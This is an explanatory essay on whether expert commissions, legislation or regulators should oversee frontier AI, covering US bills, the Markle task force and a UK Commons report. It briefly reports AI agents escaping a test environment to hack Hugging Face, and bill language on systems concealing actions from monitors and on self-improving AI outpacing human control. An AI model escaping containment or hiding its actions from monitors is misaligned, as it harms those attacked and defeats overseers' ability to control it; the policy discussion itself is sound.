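# Expert commissions outside the legislature as a means of overseeing frontier AI

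## What an expert commission is and why frontier AI has prompted calls for one

An expert commission is a panel of technical experts and stakeholders, most of them not sitting legislators. It investigates a subject and reports publicly, but cannot make law. Governments appoint such panels after disasters, before reforms, and when a subject has become too technical for ministers and members of parliament to judge unaided. The best-known examples are the royal commissions of Commonwealth countries and the presidential commissions of the United States. In the past few years, governments, international bodies and companies have set up such panels on artificial intelligence (AI). Because most legislatures have been slow to regulate the most advanced AI systems, some people now look to expert commissions to provide some of the missing oversight.

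Those systems are called frontier AI, a term that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write prose and software, answer questions and, once a company connects it to tools, operate other computer systems on its own (a model working this way is called an "agent"). A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Lawmakers need a definition that stays fixed long enough to enforce, and American bills base theirs on what goes into a model rather than what it can do. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 elementary calculations. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices, provided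 that the company offering them earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

Both thresholds are imperfect proxies. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a very capable model that falls below either of them. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the computing threshold but not lower it to cover such a model. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security revise the definitions every year. Most legislators need help judging whether 10^26 is the right number and how long it will remain so.

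In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging slower development, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax". A legislator with no technical training has little basis for choosing between these positions, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Governments in that situation have often appointed people to investigate.

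### Bodies outside the legislature

Writers on government call such panels "extra-legislative" because their members do not act as lawmakers while serving on them. Congress can still establish a commission by statute, decide who appoints its members, fund it and set its deadline, and a few senators or representatives may sit on it. But as commissioners they cannot introduce or pass bills, and their report binds no one until a legislature, regulator, treasury or company adopts its recommendations. This adoption is called uptake, and most arguments about the worth of commissions concern how much of it they get.

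A parliamentary or congressional committee differs from an expert commission in that its members are sitting legislators. The House Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy is also a group of legislators, despite its title. The same would be true of the bipartisan select committee on AI that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately urged his party's leaders to create, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out such a committee. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

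A pending proposal from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, comes closer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes their Economy of the Future Commission Act as an effort to find measures Congress could take to support workers as AI changes the job market. But the Act concerns employment rather than the safety of frontier models.

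Expert commissions come in several legal forms, which can be compared by their terms of reference and their compulsory powers. The terms of reference are the document that sets what a commission may examine and when it must report. Compulsory powers are the legal authority to demand documents and testimony, with penalties for refusal.

| Form | Who appoints it | Who sits | Can it compel evidence? | Must it publish? | When does it end? |
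|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission | The Crown, on the government's advice | Often a serving or retired judge, alone or with specialists | Usually yes in Australia, Canada and New Zealand; usually no in the UK | Rules differ by country; governments normally lay the report before parliament | When it reports, by a set date that governments often extend |
| UK statutory inquiry | A minister, under the Inquiries Act 2005 | A chair, often a judge, alone or with a panel | Yes | Yes, though the law allows some material to stay out of the published report | When it has fulfilled its terms of reference, or sooner if the minister stops it |
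| Presidential commission | The president, usually by executive order | Mostly outsiders, often including former officials | Only if Congress grants the power | The order settles this; most reports become public | On the date in the order, usually soon after the report |
| Congressional commission | Usually the leaders of both parties in Congress, sometimes with the president | Mostly or partly outsiders | Only if its founding act grants the power | The founding act settles this; the report goes to Congress | On the date in the act, usually within months of the report |
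| US federal advisory committee | The president, an agency head or, by statute, Congress | Outside experts and representatives of affected interests | No | Papers are open by default, with exceptions | After two years, unless someone renews it or a statute sets another term |
| Expert working group | A governor or minister | Academics and other specialists, by invitation | No | No general duty | When it delivers its report, or when its sponsor ends it |

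The forms overlap. Many presidential commissions are also advisory committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 and so must meet its openness requirements. The same title can also carry different powers in different countries. An Australian royal commission can summon unwilling witnesses, while a British one normally has to ask them to appear. A president can appoint a commission within a day of deciding to, but an executive order cannot give it subpoena power. Nearly all of these bodies are temporary. The exceptions are standing bodies, which have no fixed end date and report repeatedly. Advisory committees are the form most likely to become standing bodies, through renewal.

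### Inquiry, advice and oversight

People who call for an AI commission may want it to do any of three jobs, which require different resources. The Hugging Face attack is a useful example because someone could do all three in response to it.

An inquiry would establish how the agents got out of their test environment, which safeguards failed, and what OpenAI's staff knew and when. It would depend on logs, internal messages and witnesses. A panel advising on future policy might recommend how developers should isolate their tests, or how quickly they should report an escape. It would need a wide range of knowledge and some sense of what each rule would cost, but it could often do without a company's confidential records. Oversight is continuing authority to inspect an activity and require changes to it. A body with that authority over OpenAI could examine the next test environment before anything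 escaped and order the company to close it.

The Kill Switch Act shows roughly what powers oversight requires. The Secretary of Homeland Security could subpoena testimony and documents, order a developer to suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident, and verify compliance through audits, remote data or on-site inspections. Defying an order could cost a developer $20 million a day. The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court could also review the order. An ordinary expert commission can at most subpoena testimony and documents, and only until it disbands.

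Commissions of inquiry usually end by making recommendations, so one body can both investigate and advise. This often leads people to confuse inquiry with oversight, but a finding that a safeguard failed does not oblige anyone to fix it. In American politics, "oversight" also refers to congressional hearings, which adds to the confusion. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that "oversight comes first" in 2027, meaning hearings, document requests and testimony from executives. It also notes that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. Such requests can reveal a failure, but strictly speaking they are a form of inquiry, because a committee cannot order a company to change its safeguards unless Congress first passes a law.

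One institution can also combine expert advice with oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would license private organisations to verify the largest developers' safety practices, and expert panels would advise the official on granting and revoking licences. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a separate board to advise it on science and technology, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In both designs, experts advise an accountable official, who makes the decisions. Passing a law therefore doesn't rule out appointing a panel, although the debate often treats the two as strict alternatives.

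### Where legislation stands

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three of the bills before Congress deal most directly with frontier AI.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *US HB9925* (2026), on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, shows its referral to two House committees that day and no further step by early September. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic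 risk and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest developers, with $10 billion in spending and revenues above $5 billion, would also face continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. A verifier that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding.

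Rep. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill. It would require developers to keep a working means of slowing or shutting down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use the bill's emergency power only after an incident had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a finding that one was impending. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would qualify as an incident, but so would a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, even if no one was harmed. The two bills might also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal body to restrict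 a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The Sanders-Casar bill, which its sponsors unveiled on 23 September, goes much further. It would ban "artificial superintelligence" permanently and pause advanced AI development until the new department had rules in place. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a system and obtain approval before releasing it. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower threshold than the usual one, which is ability far beyond that of humans. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described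 the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cite one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees, the legislative calendar and subpoena power. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has already proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting.

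The elections did not give Democrats the votes to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the party will have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. National Law Review says Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation. It doubts that many proposals will become law before the 2028 elections, but says a major AI incident could change that.

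Meanwhile, the FRONTIER Act was losing its bipartisan support. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte wants the House to pass an AI bill dating from the summer by 3 January, when the new Congress sits. As Vedomosti describes it, the bill would fund a federal centre for AI standards at $100 million a year. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such provision, so Obernolte may have had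 a different draft in mind.

Several states have acted in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as frontier-safety measures that their July text would have displaced. State laws will probably keep setting the standard companies must meet, since Democratic proposals mostly treat a federal law as a minimum.

The European Union is further along. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide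 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers amount to full oversight, although the Commission has held them for only a few months.

The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not put legislation before Parliament. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and has no statutory power to require testing. Australia has no AI law yet either, though its government has promised one.

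People who agree that the law lags behind the technology disagree about what to do. Some would appoint a commission now, arguing that a public investigation can start before a legislature agrees on anything and can leave it better informed when it does. Others would legislate at once or build a regulator, because they think enough is already known to write workable rules and fear that a commission would give politicians a reason to wait. The two camps also disagree about how much remains to be found out, how much harm a year's delay would do, and whether a panel without legal force can get accurate information from a company or change what it does.

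A third group objects to leaving the matter to experts at all, whether on a commission or inside a regulator, because it disputes their right to decide. The FRONTIER Act illustrates this concern. Under that bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Specialists can estimate the benefits and the risk, at least roughly, but they cannot measure how many deaths a given benefit would justify. The bill would leave the first judgement on that question to licensed private organisations.

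## The case for a commission while legislation is slow

People who want a commission now mostly see it as preparation for a law. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (October 2026), Zoë Baird called on Congress to set up a bipartisan "public-private" commission on AI. Baird had been senior counsellor for technology to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, and had earlier run the Markle Foundation in New York. She points out that the heads of the leading AI companies are warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation, which industries rarely do. She thinks this should end the debate about whether to act, but that Congress is unprepared to answer the harder question of what government should do.

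Her commission would include the congressional leaders of the committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public-interest groups, AI developers and other businesses. She leaves open how many members there would be, who would choose them and whether they could subpoena evidence. If most members were sitting legislators, the commission would be closer to a congressional committee than to a body outside the legislature.

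Congress would put four questions to the commission:

1. What is the federal government's role, what capacity does it have, and what must it build? The Commerce Department has a centre that evaluates AI risks, but it belongs to an agency that develops consensus standards and does not regulate.
2. What are AI developers, and the businesses that deploy their systems, responsible for, and how should government enforce those duties?
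3. How should information about risks pass between companies, federal agencies and allied governments, so that regulators learn of a danger before it does harm?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent? Baird includes agreements with China, which she believes has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

The commission would have six months to produce a first report. Baird wants Congress to act without waiting for it, by immediately requiring government safety reviews and embedded independent reviewers, meaning outside experts who work inside the AI companies. The commission would also advise on emergency measures. These steps partly address the charge that a commission is an excuse for delay, but Congress would have to pass some contested rules without the commission's help.

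Baird points to two earlier commissions that helped the United States rethink what government was for. After the Berlin Wall fell, some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. A congressional commission proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies towards new threats, including international terrorism. Baird counts this as a success because few Americans yet understood how serious terrorism would become. But the agencies were still badly organised to deal with it in September 2001, so good early advice had not been enough. Her second example is a commission that grew out of that failure, which she helped to run.

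### The Markle task force

In March 2002 there was still no government commission on the September 11 attacks. That month the Markle Foundation announced a private one with two Washington research organisations, according to the Brookings Institution's *New Task Force Aims to Protect Nation With Better Information and Technology* (2002). Zoë Baird chaired it with James Barksdale, former chairman of the software company Netscape. The 32 other members included former national security officials, technology executives, civil-liberties advocates and the governor of Utah. They first met in April, split into three working groups and met again in July. In October they published their report, the Markle Foundation's *Protecting America's Freedom in the Information Age* (2002).

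The report concerned how the government handled intelligence. Under the Cold War system, officials saw a piece of information only if they could show a "need to know" it, and the agency that had collected it could restrict who else received it. This reduced leaks, but an FBI agent puzzled by a student at an Arizona flight school might be unable to find out what another agency knew about him. The task force proposed a decentralised network through which federal, state and local officials could share information with one another and, in some cases, with companies. The president would issue guidelines to protect privacy. The new Department of Homeland Security would lead domestic intelligence instead of the FBI, because the task force did not want officials with the power to arrest people also gathering all kinds of information from local governments and businesses (Markle Foundation, 2002).

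Baird says that agencies across the government began applying these recommendations while the 9/11 Commission was still incorporating them into its findings, and that they then became law. Baird and her task force colleagues were less positive at the time. Their second report, the Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003), found that information sharing between levels of government had "only marginally improved" in the past year and still depended heavily on which officials happened to know each other. They thought the White House and Congress understood the problem better than before, but the government still had no guidelines of the kind they had asked for.

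The panel's recommendations had more effect on law. The Markle Foundation's *Markle Task Force on National Security* traces them into executive orders and the intelligence reform act of 2004, which Congress passed 26 months after the first report. Personal connections probably helped. Philip Zelikow, the task force's executive director, later held the same position at the 9/11 Commission, and task force member Slade Gorton became a commissioner. Even so, the Markle Foundation (2009) told the incoming Obama administration that the government still could not "connect the dots". Most claims about the panel's influence come from Markle itself, so its complaints about slow progress are more credible than its account of its success.

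The comparison with AI also has a weakness. The task force advised the government on how to run its own agencies, and the president could carry out much of the advice by executive order. AI developers are private companies, and an agency cannot make them admit inspectors or report incidents without legal authority, so many of an AI commission's recommendations would have to wait for Congress.

A private panel can at least start work without an act of Congress. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran a commission on AI from October 2025 to June 2026 with members of Congress as honorary co-chairs, and published the results as *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). But no law requires anyone to appoint members to such a panel, give it information or receive its report.

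### The National AI Commission Act

In June 2023, Ted Lieu had introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. The bill would have created an official commission of 20 members, ten from each party. The Democratic and Republican leaders in each chamber would have chosen three members apiece, and the president would have chosen the other eight, four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in Congress.

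Every commissioner needed a background in at least one of four fields: computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government. No field could supply a majority. The commission would review how federal agencies oversaw AI, consider whether the country needed a new body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems, and develop binding rules that varied with the level of risk.

The bill allowed 45 days for appointments. Six months after the last appointment, the commission had to deliver an interim report with proposals for any urgent regulation or enforcement. A final report six months later would set out a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". A follow-up a year after that would correct it in light of new developments, and the commission would then close. Federal agencies had to supply information on request, but the commission had no subpoena power over companies.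 If it could not get the evidence it needed, it could only notify the relevant congressional committees and investigators. The sponsors wrote that Congress remained free to legislate before the reports came out.

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists ten co-sponsors for the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), five from each party, and no action after the day it was introduced. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. If Congress had passed it immediately, the commission's final report would have been due in August 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

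A commission created by statute is therefore subject to the same legislative delays it is supposed to relieve. It would also have difficulty meeting the timetable of Baird, who wanted the new Congress to be ready to act by spring 2027. If that Congress created the commission in its first week and took 45 days to appoint its members, a report due six months later would arrive in the second half of August.

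Lieu has since become a co-chair of the House Democrats' own AI commission, which Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported would meet throughout 2026. Democrats could set it up without Republican votes, but it lacks the balance between the parties that was central to his bill.

Warner and Rounds kept the mixed model in their proposal on AI and jobs, the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. The commission would have four sitting legislators and six outsiders as voting members, and it could issue subpoenas. Its interim report would be due within seven months and its final report within 13, according to GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*.

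### An international commission

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a related case for a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would serve many governments, one of four possible international institutions it outlined. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The main model for the commission was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess published climate research for governments. The commission would assess what advanced AI systems could do, how dangerous they might be and which measures might reduce the danger. It would also study the benefits of AI and how countries might share them.

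Ho and colleagues gave three main reasons. Experts disagreed sharply about the risks, including whether AI could cause human extinction, and the disagreement might grow as AI affected more of life. Governments might have to act together before some harms appeared, which is difficult without an accepted account of where the technology is heading. Countries that shared a view of the dangers might also become more willing to adopt precautions.

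Ho and colleagues had a narrower job in mind than Baird's. They suggested that the commission might follow the IPCC in being "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", so it would inform governments about risks without telling them which laws to pass. They hoped this would help keep politics out of the science.

They also acknowledged problems with a commission. The IPCC assessment they cited drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. Giving many countries seats would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. They thought a broadly representative commission might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that the pace of AI might call for smaller, less formal panels.

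### The argument in premises

The American case for a commission comes down to four claims:

1. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for frontier AI.
2. A panel of experts, officials and interested groups can reach agreement where the parties in Congress cannot.
3. Once the panel has published a report, inaction becomes more costly for politicians.
4. A text that is ready to enact shortens the time needed to pass a law.

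All four claims are empirical, although the one about knowledge also involves a judgement about how much a legislator should understand before voting. Even if all four are true, the case still depends on the value judgement that a better law is worth the time the commission takes.

Some of the evidence that legislators lack knowledge comes from legislators themselves. In his office's press release *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), Representative Ted Lieu said that "there is much we as Members of Congress don't know about AI". This would be a much weaker argument for a commission if workable bills already existed and were failing for other reasons, and there are signs of this. At the start of December, Obernolte had not yet signed on to Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, according to Lau and colleagues. Some of her changes concern technical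 matters such as incident reporting and audits, but another would let stricter state laws stand, and how far federal law should override the states is mainly a political question. Senate Democrats brought in technology leaders from across the country three years ago, yet Senator John Hickenlooper complains in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that Congress has made too little progress since. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees the president's veto as the largest obstacle to a strong AI law. Independent engineers could help settle the question by assessing whether the thresholds and audits in the pending bills would work. If they mostly would, the main problem is a lack of votes rather than a lack of expert advice.

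A commission could help win votes for legislation if it gave the parties a place to bargain. The Markle task force is some evidence for this, since its technology executives, privacy advocates and officials from several administrations agreed on a detailed report in six months. But a foundation had chosen them, and they were working in the year after a national disaster. Appointees who answer to party leaders might find it harder to agree.

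A commission is also easy to agree on before anyone knows what it will recommend. Supporters of the 2023 bill included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The institute wanted a central authority over advanced AI. The trade association praised lawmakers for trying to understand the technology before considering how to regulate it. Michael Karanicolas, a technology law specialist at UCLA who also supported the bill, said the real test would come with the commission's findings.

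The claim that panels can agree where parties cannot would be much weaker if an evenly balanced AI commission split along party lines or agreed only on vague principles. Evidence that the parties can agree without a commission would also weaken it considerably. Solender reported in September 2026 that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. In November more than two dozen House members joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues. The Warner–Rounds commission would decide by majority, and a party that controlled both chambers would appoint six of its ten voting members, so the commission could issue "consensus" recommendations that the other party's appointees had all opposed. The 2023 bill would have made that much harder by giving the parties equal numbers.

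A public report could plausibly put pressure on politicians to act, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Lieu argued that a commission would show the public the reasoning behind its recommendations, which would make it harder for politicians to dismiss them without giving reasons of their own. Markle's 2003 report did attract attention. Government Executive's *Slow to Share* (2003) described it as "already inspiring public debate", and two Washington research groups arranged an event to criticise it. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how often governments adopted similar recommendations from prominent and obscure reports. If the rates were the same, publicity would not be making the difference. A new report on AI might add little pressure in any case, since Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, already want the government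 to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

The claim that a commission would speed up legislation by giving Congress a ready text has the most evidence against it, because Congress already has several. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft. Lieu and his two fellow co-chairs rejected it in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The FRONTIER Act followed a month later and was still in committee in early September. A supporter of a commission could reply that individual members wrote those texts, and that one already agreed by appointees of both parties would do better. That is reasonable, but it means a commission would speed up legislation only if its appointees reached real agreement. Comparing how long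 Congress took to pass bills based on a commission's text with how long it took to pass similar bills without one would help to settle the matter. If the bills based on a commission's text passed no faster, a ready text would be a poor reason to appoint a commission.

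## The case for legislating or building a regulator at once

Opponents of another commission point out that Congress already has plenty of bills to work on. Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). A commission would be slow to add to them. On the timetable in Lieu's 2023 bill, a commission created in the first week of January 2027 would deliver its final report in late February 2028. The Congress that requested the report would then have about ten months left, most of them during a presidential election campaign.

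Appointing a commission is also one of the easiest things a politician can do about a problem. It makes news without forcing anyone to vote on licensing or liability, and legislators who never wanted a law can support the commission and later oppose its recommendations. Meanwhile, the public alarm that makes a difficult vote possible may fade. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the "AI policy window is open, for now", according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

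Supporters of immediate legislation also think the main rules are no longer in serious doubt. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a committee of British MPs and a group of experts advising California's governor all proposed that outsiders check developers' safety claims and that a public authority be able to stop a dangerous model. Amodei's proposals are described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and the Californian ones in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both measures among its minimum conditions for a federal law.

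Even with this much agreement, people who accept both principles can still disagree about which models to cover, who should test them and whether state laws should remain in force. ARI itself concedes that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text".

### What earlier studies in Congress produced

Congress has already studied AI at length. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings with executives, researchers and campaigners. Their roadmap, released in May 2024, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, according to WFTV.

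House leaders set up a bipartisan task force in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair, and it reported that December. According to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), the task force's principles included taking "an incremental approach" and leaving regulation to the agencies responsible for each sector.

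Neither effort led to a federal law on frontier AI. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but the act does not address the safety of frontier models. In January 2026, 13 months after his task force reported, Obernolte told a House hearing that it was critical for Congress to enact a federal framework (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

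The draft Obernolte and Trahan circulated that June ran to nearly 270 pages. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a basis in law and $100 million a year. It is therefore probably the summer bill that Obernolte still wants the House to pass. Large developers would have had to report critical safety incidents, but the centre's standards would have been voluntary.

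The forums and the task force led to no laws on frontier safety. Bad timing was part of the reason, since both reported in the last year of a Congress and the Republicans who controlled the next one concentrated on innovation. This is a reason to doubt that study leads to decisions, whoever does it. But the members of both bodies were sitting legislators, so their record doesn't show that a panel of outsiders would do worse.

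### A joint select committee

The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a committee of senators and representatives to address the danger of automated AI research and development. The center, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, considers this threat urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively". In a 2024 press release, it commended the House task force for seeking common ground.

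Automated AI research and development means using AI to design, train and test its successors. Some fear that AI will take over so much of this work that new models arrive faster than people can check them. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI builds the next model with no human involvement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The UK's AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the institute is right, spending a year on study is riskier than it would be for most technologies.

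Some of the proposed responses would be much easier to enact than others. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). ARI would start by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also includes disclosure among its 23 measures, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Congress could require all three without first deciding whether to ban anything.

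The main reason to prefer legislators to outside experts is that legislators can vote for the text they negotiate and persuade colleagues to join them. A joint committee would also let the two chambers, which must pass identical text, negotiate together. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat who wants a select committee in the Senate, says AI affects the work of many existing committees, from intelligence to financial markets. In his September letter, reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), he argued that task forces and working groups had helped members learn but could not replace a standing institution that produces legislation.

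However, a select committee can send a bill to the floor only if the resolution creating it grants that power. Luján's committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones by holding hearings, coordinating their work and recommending policy. A committee limited to those tasks would, like a commission, depend on others to act. A stronger one would take work away from powerful committee chairs. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says moving AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, wants to see the details first (WFTV).

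Even a strong mandate may not be enough. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed that any bill it agreed on would get a vote without amendments. Its twelve members, six from each party, could not agree on one. An AI committee might do better because opinion on AI divides less neatly by party, but divisions within the parties are also a problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two rival coalitions, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI development, and one of pragmatists from both parties who want to speed up its adoption.

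At a House roundtable in April, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said "I don't have faith in this institution" to put sensible safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). A new committee would also lack the technical staff that Congress had until 1995, when the Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed its Office of Technology Assessment. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding that capacity.

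### The British case for a regulator

In the UK, a committee of sitting legislators has shown that it can at least investigate quickly. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, began its AI inquiry on 13 October 2026. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of both companies and of Meta and Google DeepMind at the same session. Five weeks later it published a first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

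The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards. Five concern information. The government has no legal right of access to models, whistleblowers have too little protection, and nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently, produce evidence of safety before a release, or report incidents. Three concern control. There are too few limits on how companies train, contain and use models internally, no powers to halt a deployment, and too few safeguards for models that a company cannot recall after release. The other two are the lack of any definition of acceptable risk and weak arrangements for liability and redress.

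The committee wants statutory powers because the AI Security Institute relies on the companies' cooperation and has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or learn of an incident. A company that disagrees with the institute's assessment can release the model anyway. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Voluntary access had already failed once. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 another Commons committee found the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit.

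The committee therefore asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should bear, and the institute would give them technical evidence. Keeping the regulator and the institute separate may help the institute keep the companies' cooperation, since researchers might speak less freely to testers who could also shut down their work.

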